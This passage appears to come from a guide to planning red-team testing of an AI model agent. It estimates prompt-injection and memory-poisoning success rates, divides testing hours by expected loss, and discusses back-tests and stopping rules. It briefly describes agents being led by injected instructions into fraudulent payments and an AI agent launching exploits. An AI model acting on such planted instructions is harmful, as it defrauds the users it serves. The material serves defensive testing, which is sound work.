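This holds only if the tries are independent and representative of what attackers would send. If the 300 emails are ten tricks with 30 wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect whether a trick works, the team has effectively made ten observations, and up to 26% of such tricks could still work.

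In July 2026, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported. By the same rule, the success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent tries would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, since single tries against the same model in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded only 0.2% of the time.

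The bound doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts, because someone who studies the assistant and designs an attack for it isn't drawing from the attacks the team sampled. The jump from 11% to 81% shows this. Dziemian and colleagues also cite work in which adaptive attacks broke defences that earlier attacks had reportedly broken 0% of the time.

The choice of attacks can even guarantee that an agent passes the test. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 95 attacks they released publicly beat Qwen but no closed model. A company whose agent runs on one of those closed models would learn almost nothing from seeing it resist these attacks.

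### What success rates do to the order

A high success rate should move an attack class up the list only if someone is likely to try it and a success would do real damage. Even if the junk mail attack from the earlier table worked every time, its expected loss would rise only from $3,000 to $6,000 a year, still far below the payment attack's $18,000.

When threat classes have closer expected losses, borrowed success rates can decide their order. Suppose the team keeps its earlier figures for attempts and damage but takes success rates from Chen and colleagues, using the rate for skills for the malicious add-on and the rate for outside material for the payment attack. With the GPT-5.4 agent's rates, the add-on ranks first at about $16,700 a year, against $13,300 for the payment attack. With Claude Code's rates, the payment attack ranks first at about $11,800, against $5,600 for the add-on.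 The team needs to measure success rates on its own assistant before it can trust either order.

A test can lower a threat class's expected loss by a much larger factor than it can raise it. If the payment attack's success rate turned out to be 100% instead of the assumed 30%, its expected loss would rise from $18,000 to $60,000. At 0.2%, the loss would fall to $120. But a low success rate doesn't justify dropping an attack that could do enormous damage. CAISI makes this point about the theft of large amounts of user data, which seldom succeeded in its tests.

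None of the rates above covers poisoned memory that takes effect in a later session. The 2026 competition, for example, gave the agent only one turn to respond. If the team leaves the success rate for poisoned memory blank, its spreadsheet will calculate an expected loss of zero and rank the threat last, even though the rate is unknown and could be high. Entering a wide range, such as 5% to 80%, is more accurate. With half an attempt a year and $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is then between $2,500 and $40,000. That range extends from below the expected loss for junk mail to above that for the payment attack, so the team can't rank poisoned memory until it has tested it.

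## Dividing the testing hours

The example team has 200 hours to test five attack classes. To divide the hours, it needs an expected loss for each class and a guess at how much of that loss an hour of testing removes. The figures in this table are invented and replace those in the earlier examples.

| Class | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
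| Injected instructions | 400 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Flawed tool server | 20 | 5% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Poisoned memory | 10 | 2% | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Compromised software package | 0.1 | 20% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| The assistant's own destructive mistake | 100,000 tasks | 0.001% | $20,000 | $20,000 |

A real team would get the number of attempts from its filters and logs, and the success rates from tests of its own assistant. The five expected losses add up to $210,000 a year.

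### What an hour of testing achieves

Suppose that *h* hours of testing a class, followed by repairs, remove this share of its expected loss:

*share removed = 1 − e^(−0.02h)*

The first hour removes about 2% of the loss, and each later hour removes about 2% of what remains. About half the loss is gone after 35 hours, and about three quarters after 70.

The best evidence that testing has diminishing returns comes from fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software until it crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines let them find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug took exponentially more machines; their example is twice as many for every new bug.

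These results don't confirm the exact curve above. In the fuzzing data, the number of bugs kept growing slowly with no clear ceiling, and the researchers counted bugs rather than losses. The 2% is also optimistic if testers keep rewording one trick, as the attack tools in the *PIPETTE* experiment may have done. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year.

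### Equal benefit from the last hour

If the last hour spent testing injected instructions averts $400 of loss and the last hour spent testing flawed tool servers averts $200, moving an hour from the tool servers to the injected instructions averts about $200 more. The team can keep moving hours this way until the last hour averts the same amount in every threat class it tests. A class gets no hours if its first hour would avert less than that amount.

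For a class with expected loss *L*, the benefit of one more hour after *h* hours is:

*0.02 × L × e^(−0.02h)*

The part after 0.02 is the loss still left in the class. An hour of testing removes 2% of that loss in any class, so the benefit is equal when every tested class has the same remaining loss, *R*. Each class then gets 50 × ln(*L*/*R*) hours, and the team chooses *R* so that the hours add up to 200.

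With all five classes in the calculation, *R* is about $14,200. Poisoned memory has $10,000 at stake, less than *R*, so it would get a negative number of hours. The team drops it and solves again for the other four classes, which raises *R* to about $15,600.

| Class | Hours | Loss averted | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 93 | $84,400 | $15,600 |
| Flawed tool server | 47 | $24,400 | $15,600 |
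| Poisoned memory | 0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Compromised software package | 47 | $24,400 | $15,600 |
| The assistant's own destructive mistake | 13 | $4,400 | $15,600 |

This plan averts about $138,000 a year. The last hour in each tested class averts about $311, which is more than the hourly testing cost of about $140 from the first section. Testing beyond 200 hours would therefore pay for itself within a year, until the total reached about 380 hours. That ignores the cost of repairs, which could be much larger than the cost of testing.

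Testing often reduces the loss faster in some classes than in others. If the team can automate the cleanups that reveal the assistant's own mistakes, an hour of testing for those mistakes might remove 4% of the loss instead of 2%. The first hour would then avert about $800, as much as the first hour on tool servers, although the expected loss from the assistant's mistakes is half as large.

Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, used simulations to compare ways of choosing risk-reduction measures. Choosing them by the size of the risk sometimes achieved only 60% of the best possible risk reduction for the same money. Choosing them by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets.

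Cox assumed that the measures don't affect each other, but for an agent they often do. If the company responds to injected instructions by requiring approval for payments and outgoing email, poisoned memory also becomes less dangerous, and the team should recalculate. Todinov proves in *Optimal allocation of limited resources among discrete risk-reduction options* that in some systems with parallel branches, it is best to spend the budget on parts of the same branch. Improving parts chosen at random from different branches reduces the risk less.

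### Simpler rules on the same table

A team might prefer a rule that needs no logarithms. The next table compares five rules, first with the original figures and then after changing only the frequency of package attacks, from once in ten years to once a year.

| How the team divides 200 hours | Loss averted, original figures | Loss averted, frequent package attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit from the last hour | $138,000 | $448,000 |
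| In proportion to expected loss | $136,000 | $439,000 |
| In proportion to successes per year | $124,000 | $188,000 |
| Equal hours for each class | $116,000 | $314,000 |
| In proportion to loss per success | $52,000 | $403,000 |

With the original figures, dividing the hours by severity is by far the worst rule. It gives 185 hours to compromised packages and fewer than five to each of the other threats, so the team barely tests for injected instructions, which account for almost half the expected loss. Dividing the hours by yearly successes works much better, though it gives compromised packages only one hour.

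With the change, severity beats both equal hours and yearly successes. The most damaging class now also has the largest expected loss, so a rule based only on damage happens to pick the right one. Neither column shows that severity or likelihood is the better guide in general, because one could choose numbers that make either rule look bad.

The second rule comes within 2% of the best result in both columns, so if the team has plenty of hours, it can just divide them in proportion to expected loss. With only 20 hours, that split would avert about $24,000 in losses, while spending all 20 on injected instructions would avert about $33,000.

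### When the estimates are wrong

One objection is that the plan looks precise only because someone made up the inputs. Nobody knows that package attacks happen 0.1 times a year, and using that guess to calculate a figure of 47 hours doesn't make the guess more accurate.

The plan can tolerate fairly large errors, however. Suppose the true expected loss from injected instructions, the largest class, is $50,000, half of what the team assumed. The original plan would avert about $95,500 in losses, about 2% less than the $97,700 averted by a plan based on the correct figure.

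A tenfold error is more serious. If package attacks are ten times as frequent as the team thinks, the best plan gives them about 128 hours instead of 47. Injected instructions get 59 hours, tool servers get 13, and the assistant's own mistakes get none. The team should therefore spend little time on whether a rate is 0.1 or 0.15, and more on estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

For those estimates, the team can write down a range instead of a single figure and check whether the division of hours changes much between the two ends. If it doesn't, any figure in the range will do. In this case the hours do change, so the team should also compare how much harm the plan for each end would avert if the other end turned out to be true.

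| Hours on compromised packages | If attacks come once in ten years | If attacks come once a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | $138,000 | $358,000 | $248,000 |
| 108 | $125,000 | $444,000 | $284,000 |
| 128 | $115,000 | $448,000 | $281,000 |

Underestimating the attack rate costs the company about $90,000, while overestimating it costs about $23,000. If the team considers the two rates equally likely, the best plan is the 108-hour one, which is based on their average of 0.55 attacks a year. Using the average works in general because the loss a plan averts in a class is proportional to the expected loss in that class.

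The average is often higher than people expect. Someone who thinks in multiples might put the middle of the range at about 0.3, which is roughly three times the low end and a third of the high end. Using 0.3 would give the class too few hours. If the team's estimates are linked, for example if the most frequent attacks would also do the most damage, the team should also average the expected losses themselves.

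### Testing an uncertain class first

The original plan gives poisoned memory no testing hours. That makes sense if the team is confident in the 2% success rate, but the 2% may be an average of very different possibilities. For example, there might be a 10% chance that attackers would succeed one time in five and a 90% chance that they would never succeed. The expected loss would then be either $100,000 a year or zero, depending on which is true.

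Suppose five hours are enough for 20 independent tries at planting a false memory. If the true success rate is 20%, all 20 would fail only about 1% of the time, so the test would almost always show whether the attack works. If it does, the team can move about 72 of its remaining 195 hours to poisoned memory and avert about $48,000 more in losses than if it had ignored that class. Given a 10% chance that the attack works, the test is worth about $4,800 on average, while five more hours on the familiar classes would avert about $1,600.

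Like the payment test in the first section, a short trial is valuable because the team can change its plan in response, in this case by moving hours between classes. A trial is therefore most valuable in a class where the result could be very different from the estimate and the team still has time to respond.

An experiment with US Cyber Command staff offers some support for starting broadly. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues divided twelve people into two teams to search for bugs in internet router software. Each team spent four days on a narrow search, working intensively on two programs, and four days on a broad one, choosing from about 1,000 programs. During the broad search, the leaders encouraged everyone to give up quickly and pick targets they could handle in two hours. The teams did the two searches in opposite orders.

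When the researchers ran the teams' automated tests three times, the broad searches found between 23 and 49 bugs per run, and the narrow ones found between 2 and 4. The comparison favours the broad searches because 1,000 programs contain more easy bugs than two, and the two programs were harder than average. The researchers agree, but argue that this is why a team shouldn't commit to one target too early. Their bug count doesn't account for severity, though, and one stolen database may matter more than a hundred harmless crashes.

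The researchers' way of dividing the work would suit the example team. Beginners try each target briefly, write down what stopped them and pass the difficult ones to more experienced colleagues. A junior tester could spend two hours on each of the five classes, so the experts would start with notes on all of them. The researchers also propose estimating the profit from a target as likelihood times value, minus time times skill. This accounts for the cost of an expert's time, but the team would have to express both products in money before subtracting.

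Automated testers can keep adjusting the plan as results arrive. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that first tests each of 12 kinds of risk once, then mostly uses a method called Thompson sampling to choose the next one. For each kind of risk, the system draws a random failure rate for the agent from the range that fits the results so far, then tests the risk with the highest draw. The range is wide after one failure in two tests, but narrow and centered near 30% after 30 failures in 100. A risk with few tests therefore still gets a high draw now and then, so the system doesn't abandon it after one or two attacks that the agent resists.

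The system found more failures than a fixed set of prompts on every model the researchers compared. On agents, the fixed prompts found almost none. But counting failures would mislead the example team. Compromised packages have the highest success rate in its table, at 20%, while injected instructions, the class with the largest expected loss, have one of the lowest, at 0.5%. The program would therefore tend to neglect injected instructions.

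The team could correct this by multiplying each drawn success rate by the number of attempts and the loss per success. A drawn rate of 1% would then count as $200,000 for injected instructions and $5,000 for poisoned memory. The team would also have to exclude the adaptive results from its estimates of how often attacks succeed overall, because the program deliberately runs more tests on whatever is failing.

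### A reserve for severe classes

An exploratory test needs a specific doubt, such as whether the assistant will store a false memory, but some classes of threat are so new that the team can't say what it is unsure about. Schneier (2008), in *Does Risk Management Make Sense?*, objected that in security "we often lack the data to do risk management well". A reader commented that even actuaries have only past data, and that large organisations record their breaches and investigate the causes. That is a fair reply for threats such as stolen laptops, but an organisation that has never run an agent has no such records.

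A simple precaution is to reserve some hours for severe classes that would otherwise get none, whatever their expected loss. If the team reserves 20 of its 200 hours and divides the other 180 as before, the main plan averts about $6,500 less. By the team's own estimates, spending the reserve on poisoned memory averts about $3,300, so the reserve appears to cost $3,200 a year.

The reserve is a kind of insurance, and it is worthwhile if the true expected loss from poisoned memory is more than about $20,000, twice the estimate. An error of that size is quite likely for a class that nobody has tested. The team could also use some of these hours to look for attacks that aren't on its list, since a formula based on the list can't assign hours to them.

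Ten per cent is a judgement, and the right share depends on how much the team already knows. A company testing its first agent might reserve a third of its hours, while one that has tested similar agents for years might need only a few. The team should set the share before testing starts, because once it has found a promising weakness, it will always have a reason to keep working on it.

Writing up the results also takes time. *Agentic Security: A Systematization of Tools, Failure Modes, and Design Laws for LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) advises reserving 5% to 10% of each session's budget for reporting. It also recommends labelling every class whose testing the budget cut short as "bounded by time". In the original plan, poisoned memory would need this label, because a manager might otherwise read an empty page as a clean result.

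### Losses too large to average

A 2% yearly chance of losing $2 million has the same expected loss as a certain yearly loss of $40,000. A large bank might consider the two equal, but a company with $1.5 million in cash would not, because one successful package attack would close it. Averages also make the danger look remote, even though a 2% yearly chance means an 18% chance of at least one such loss within ten years.

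The company could put a higher price on the disaster by counting everything the owners and employees would lose if the company closed. That keeps the calculation the same, but the price is hard to agree on. It may be easier to set a limit on the disaster's probability and divide the remaining hours according to expected loss.

For example, suppose the company wants at most a 0.5% chance a year of a successful package attack. The original 47 hours of testing would reduce the chance from 2% to only about 0.8%, so the team needs 69 hours to reach the target. If it divides the other 131 hours as well as possible, the whole plan averts about $136,000 in losses a year instead of $138,000, a small reduction in exchange for a much lower chance of ruin.

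If the company instead set the limit at 0.05%, the class would need about 184 hours of testing, leaving almost none for the others. The company should then consider removing the ability instead of testing it, for instance by not letting the assistant install packages.

### Risk matrices and decision trees

Many companies avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid with frequency on one side, severity on the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each square. Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

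Both problems appear if the example team uses a simple matrix. Suppose the team calls a class frequent if attacks succeed at least once in ten years, and severe if a successful attack costs at least $50,000. A class with both properties is high risk, and a class with one is medium risk.

| Class | Successes per year | Loss per success | Matrix rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
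| Injected instructions | 2 | $50,000 | High | $100,000 |
| Poisoned memory | 0.2 | $50,000 | High | $10,000 |
| Flawed tool server | 1 | $40,000 | Medium | $40,000 |
| Compromised software package | 0.02 | $2,000,000 | Medium | $40,000 |
| The assistant's own destructive mistake | 1 | $20,000 | Medium | $20,000 |

Poisoned memory has the smallest expected loss in the table but gets the same rating as injected instructions, whose expected loss is ten times as large. It also ranks above compromised packages, because the matrix treats a $2 million loss the same as a $50,000 loss.

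Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when more severe risks tend to be less frequent. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, with "high" starting at 0.5, and frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15 and gets a medium rating, but its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and gets a low rating, but its risk is 0.14. In this example, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one.

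Severe events are commonly rarer than mild ones, since organisations work hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) examined how much this matters in practice in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, by putting 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions into a risk matrix. The severe infections were much rarer than the mild ones, with a correlation of −0.81 between severity and frequency.

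The matrix nevertheless separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. Its main fault was that the "low" group contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers got a reversed ranking only when they added invented infections that fitted the pattern of the real ones. They conclude that matrices can inform a decision but shouldn't determine it. The example team could use one to start a discussion about its five classes, but not to divide 200 hours.

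A decision tree is a better substitute for numbers because each question can lead straight to an action. Shimizu and Hashimoto chose a tree for ordinary software flaws for this reason, arguing that security staff need clear instructions more than another score to interpret. SSVC works in a similar way. For the example team, a tree might be:

- If one success could cost $1 million or more, spend 40 hours on the class, however rare the attack is.
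- Otherwise, if outsiders attempt the attack at least once a day, spend 80 hours.
- If they attempt it at least once a month, spend 40 hours.
- In all other cases, spend 20 hours.

This split gives 80 hours to injected instructions, 40 each to tool servers and packages, and 20 each to poisoned memory and the assistant's own mistakes. It averts about $134,000, almost as much as the best plan, and it tests every class. The team also needs only rough answers, such as "daily" or "monthly".

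The match is so close partly because the tree was designed for this table. If package attacks become ten times as frequent, a team following the tree still spends 40 hours on them and averts $332,000 instead of $448,000. A tree's thresholds and hours also contain implicit estimates, which people may forget to revise. A tree is a reasonable choice for a team that can't agree on numbers, as long as someone checks the thresholds whenever the agent or the attacks change.

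### What red teams and AI developers do

Sinha and colleagues recommend that red teams weigh risk against likelihood before an exercise starts, by estimating the value of the system's assets and the likelihood of exploitation. Teams should also describe the attackers they expect, based on evidence about real ones, and update those descriptions often. The example team would therefore fill in the table before anyone writes a malicious email.

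They argue that this is normal in ordinary security but rare in AI. In an earlier review of research on both kinds of red teaming, none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported a planning stage before the exercise. The authors also repeat a criticism that AI security researchers pursue small gains in attack success rates and neglect the harm an attack would do. However, published papers may leave out planning that took place, and the authors argue for their approach but do not test it.

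The companies that build the most advanced models publish even less about how they weigh severity and probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%.

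None of the 12 companies published severity or probability scores for the ways its models might cause a catastrophe, or defined the risk it would accept as severity times probability. OpenAI, for example, described severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company has reached its risk limit or quietly raised it.

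Cohere and NVIDIA came closer. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of different harms on a scale from low to very high. It had the clearest process for setting priorities, although its overall score was the lowest. NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but didn't seem to apply the formula to specific scenarios.

The review covers what companies wrote down, and they may do more in private. Its subject also differs from the example team's. The probability of an AI-assisted biological attack is much harder to estimate than the number of malicious emails an assistant receives, so a developer has a better excuse for leaving it out. Stelling and colleagues also found that none of the 12 policies committed the company to using red-team findings to update its picture of how harm might happen, an omission that is harder to excuse.

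## Checking the order and changing it

All three estimates in the expected-loss formula can change after the example team has divided its hours, so an order that was right in January may be wrong by June.

### Why an order goes stale

Attackers move to targets that are less well defended. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, which are flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022, while software and equipment for companies reached a record 48%. The researchers, who work for Google, take the fall in browsers' share as a sign that browser makers' defences are working, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

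The agent also changes. If the company lets the example assistant delete files, an email that could once lead only to junk mail could now lead to destroyed records. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model's access to tools can significantly influence what a red team finds, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

Attacks also take less skilled work than before, so more people can try them. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported in 2026 that it had for the first time found a criminal with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) described an attack framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

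Under the plan in the previous section, losses could rise sharply if attackers changed targets. After 93 hours of testing and the repairs that follow, each attempt to inject instructions costs the company about $39 on average. Each attempt to poison the memory, which the plan leaves untested, costs $1,000. If attackers switched 100 of their 400 yearly injection attempts to memory poisoning, the expected loss from poisoning would rise from $10,000 to $110,000, while the loss from injection would fall by only $3,900. Attackers could switch easily because the same kind of email can carry either attack. The team should therefore calculate the loss per attempt for each class of threat as well as the loss per year.

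### When an unpredictable plan helps

Game theorists study this problem with security games, in which a defender can't guard everything and an attacker who knows the defender's habits picks a target. A fixed plan does badly because the attacker picks a target the defender never guards.

Suppose an employee has time each day to check either the emails or the web pages that the assistant reads, and a check always stops an attack. A theft through email brings the attacker $60,000, and one through a web page brings $20,000. If the employee always checks email, the attacker uses web pages and gets $20,000. If the employee checks email on a random 75% of days and web pages on the rest, an attack through email succeeds 25% of the time and one through a web page succeeds 75% of the time. Either attack then brings the attacker $15,000 on average, which is less than the $20,000 they get when the employee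 always checks email.

Red teaming is different because a repair keeps protecting the assistant after the testers move on, and most criminals can't see a company's test plan. So choosing threat classes at random would mostly take hours away from the classes where testing prevents the most loss.

Varying the plan helps when attackers can predict it, for example because many companies follow the order of the same public top-ten list. It also helps if the company's developers know which attacks will be tested and prepare the assistant only for those. It doesn't affect the assistant's own destructive mistakes, since no attacker is choosing a target. The example team could keep its main division of hours and randomly choose which low-ranked class gets the 20 reserved hours.

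### More flaws, but not a larger share exploited

Two studies measured how AI is changing attacks on ordinary software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) analyses VulnCheck's broader list of exploited flaws for the first half of 2026. The Google figures below come from accounts of the study in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

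| | Google | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 5,045 in January 2026, 10,740 in August | 45% more than in the previous half-year |
| Flaws exploited | 141 in eight months, 127 in all of 2025 | 495 in six months, 10% more than in the previous half-year |
| Exploited flaws as a share of published flaws | 0.23% in 2026 | 1.4%, down from 2.7% in late 2023 |
| Earliest attacks | 11 zero-days a month, up from 8 | 23% of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication, down from 29% |

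The claim that attackers exploit flaws sooner than they used to is easy to confuse with the claim that they exploit a larger share of flaws.

Evidence is mixed on whether attackers are exploiting flaws sooner. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, close to the totals for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). A surge of new flaws can also lower the median without attackers getting any faster, because it makes the typical exploited flaw newer.

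In Google's data, attackers seem to have sped up mainly on flaws that are already public. Subtracting the zero-days from the monthly totals leaves about 2.5 such flaws a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which reveals what the patch repaired. In one case, a group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven.

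IT Brief New Zealand reported a much more dramatic figure from the Zero Day Clock project, a mean time to exploitation of minus 8 hours in July 2026, compared with 21.5 days in 2025. A few very early attacks can make the mean negative. For example, if attackers first use nine flaws ten days after publication and a tenth 100 days before, the mean is minus one day. The project also classed more than 80% of exploited flaws as zero-days, so it is probably counting a very different set of flaws from VulnCheck's.

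Neither study supports the claim that attackers are exploiting a larger share of flaws in general. Google's 127 exploited flaws are about 0.25% of the roughly 50,000 flaws published in 2025, almost the same as the 0.23% for 2026. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly listed as exploited by the number newly published. That ratio fell, but part of the fall may be temporary because attackers may not have got round to the newest flaws yet.

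The most serious flaws may be an exception. Exploitation of flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, about four times as many per month. This is partly because there were more such flaws to exploit. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that monthly high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

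Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The figure also doesn't measure whether attackers used AI, which they can do even when a person found the flaw, so it is not evidence that AI makes little difference to attackers.

### What this does to a forecast

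If attacks come sooner, a forecast can rank the flaws correctly but too late, because signs such as published exploit code may not exist yet. A company can respond by checking the scores more often and repairing flaws faster. Retraining the model on last year's attacks would not make those signs appear earlier.

A change in the share of flaws that attackers exploit affects the probabilities instead. Suppose a model trained on older data gives each of 1,000 flaws a 10% chance of being exploited, but attackers now exploit flaws half as often. They will exploit about 50, rather than the 100 the model predicts. If the share has halved for every kind of flaw, the ranking is still correct and only the percentages need adjusting. If it has fallen for most flaws but risen for high-risk ones, the ranking is wrong too.

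The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without reducing the danger. If the number of published flaws doubles and the share exploited halves, attackers exploit as many flaws as before. The company then has the same expected loss but twice as many flaws to sort through.

Forecasts can lose accuracy slowly in calmer periods. Empirical Security reported that version 3 of EPSS became only slightly less accurate over the two years before version 4 replaced it. That was before the 2026 surge, so it may not be a good guide to how quickly the current version will lose accuracy.

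Most of this evidence concerns only one of the example team's rows, the flawed tool server. Google counted 782 flaws published in 2026 in frameworks for running agents. Mascellino reports that attackers had exploited only a handful of the AI-related flaws Google tracked, while Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI systems. These figures are a reason to raise the estimate of attempts on tool servers somewhat. They don't show how many emails with hidden instructions the assistant will receive.

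### Comparing the order with later events

The team can check its ranking with a back-test, which compares an old forecast with what happened afterwards. Before testing begins, the team saves a dated copy of the list, with the three estimates and the planned hours for each class. It must not edit this copy, because people easily persuade themselves that they expected whatever happened. After six months or a year, it sorts the new incidents and newly discovered flaws into the same classes.

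Suppose the classes that got 60% of the testing hours account for 13 of 20 later incidents, or 65%. In the terms used for patching, the effort was 60% and the coverage 65%, so the order did little better than chance. If each incident had a 60% chance of falling in those classes, 13 or more would do so about 42% of the time. Seventeen or more would do so less than 2% of the time, so 17 of 20 would be much better evidence that the order was better than chance.

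The example team ranks by expected loss, so it should compare losses as well as incidents. If the 13 incidents cost $360,000 and the other seven cost $40,000, the favoured classes account for 90% of the losses but 65% of the incidents, and the order looks much better when judged by losses. But one expensive incident can decide this result, so the team should report both percentages.

A single company will rarely have 20 incidents in a year. The team can add incidents from companies with similar agents, or flaws that outside researchers report, but should count these separately. It should also compare its order with simpler rules on the same data, such as giving every threat equal testing hours or following the order of the AIVSS scores. If equal hours would have done as well, the team's estimates did not help.

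### When good testing looks like bad ranking

A back-test can make a good plan look bad, because if testing leads to repairs, the classes tested the most should have fewer incidents afterwards.

The earlier plan gives 70% of its hours to injected instructions and flawed tool servers. Without testing, these two classes would account for about 71% of successful attacks and accidents. Suppose the repairs work exactly as the plan assumes, by making such attacks and accidents rarer.

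| Class | Hours | Successes per year without testing | Successes per year after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 93 | 2.00 | 0.31 |
| Flawed tool server | 47 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Poisoned memory | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Compromised software package | 47 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The assistant's own destructive mistake | 13 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The two classes now account for only 42% of the successes. Every estimate was correct and every repair worked, but a back-test that counted successes would make it look as if the team had tested the wrong things. If the team then moved its hours to the assistant's own mistakes and stopped maintaining its defences against injection, the old attacks could start working again.

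Blocked attempts help check the estimated number of attacks because repairing the assistant doesn't usually change how many malicious emails arrive. If the filter catches 400 emails with hidden instructions in a year, the estimate of 400 attempts was about right, or too low if others got through. Near misses are also useful, such as when the assistant prepares a fraudulent payment and an employee refuses to approve it, because the attack got past the assistant and failed only at the last step.

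The team can also replay the blocked emails against an isolated copy of the assistant as it was before the repairs. If 2 of the 400 succeed, the original estimate of a 0.5% success rate looks reasonable, even if none would work against the repaired version. OWASP's explanation for the low number of recorded injections lacked this kind of evidence.

Blocked attempts are still incomplete evidence, because attackers who keep failing may give up or move to another class of attack. The team should therefore look at the trend in every class. If injection attempts fall while memory poisoning attempts rise, that suggests attackers have changed targets.

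### When to stop testing a class

Going a while without finding anything new is an unreliable sign that testing can stop, though teams often rely on it. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran a fuzzer on an image-processing program and recorded each new path it took through the code. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without a new path, even though it had found only about 78% of the estimated total. By 24 hours it had found about 98%, but its most recent new path had come just 31 seconds earlier.

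Böhme recommends a rule that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed:

*chance that the next try reveals a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of tries*

If the example team makes 300 tries and sees six kinds of flaw exactly once, the chance that the next try reveals a new kind is about 6/300, or 2%. To see why, imagine that any one of the 300 tries came last. It would have revealed a new kind only if no other try had revealed the same kind, which is true of six tries.

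At a 2% chance per try, the team should expect to need about 50 more tries to find another kind of flaw. If 20 tries take five hours, as in the earlier trial of poisoned memory, 50 tries take 12.5 hours and cost about $1,750. The team can stop if finding the next kind of flaw is probably worth less than $1,750. A related formula estimates how many kinds remain to be found. If six kinds have appeared exactly once and three exactly twice, the estimate is 6² ÷ (2 × 3), or six more.

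The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **The team defines a "kind" in advance.** If testers count every rewording as a new kind, the estimate will be too high.
- **Each try is a fresh draw from the same range of attacks.** Testers who find a trick usually try it again. If they repeat each of the six rare tricks once, no kind has appeared exactly once and the estimate falls to zero, though they have learned nothing about what they missed. They should leave such follow-ups out of the count.
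- **Attackers use the same range of attacks as the testers.** Böhme notes that the estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. A team that writes only English emails learns nothing about instructions hidden in images.

Böhme's fuzzer also broke the second assumption, because it built new inputs from earlier ones that had worked. The estimates were still reasonably accurate when tests on six programs used a total of 8.2 months of computing time. But they can miss sudden jumps. On the image program, the share of code the fuzzer had run rose from 70.5% to 83.3% between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, against a forecast of 71.7%. A tester who finds a new way into the assistant's memory might likewise discover several new kinds of flaw in an afternoon.

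If the team finds no flaws, the rule gives a chance of zero, which is too optimistic. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to count kinds of program behaviour instead, whether or not they are errors. For the assistant, these might include ignoring an instruction, asking the user about it, or preparing a payment and then cancelling it. The chance of seeing a new kind of behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that the next try exposes a flaw.

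The rule also ignores damage, so testers shouldn't use it to decide when to stop testing for rare disasters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a tester thinks an agent is equally likely to do harm in 0.1% of tries or in 0.05%. After 520 tries without harm, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

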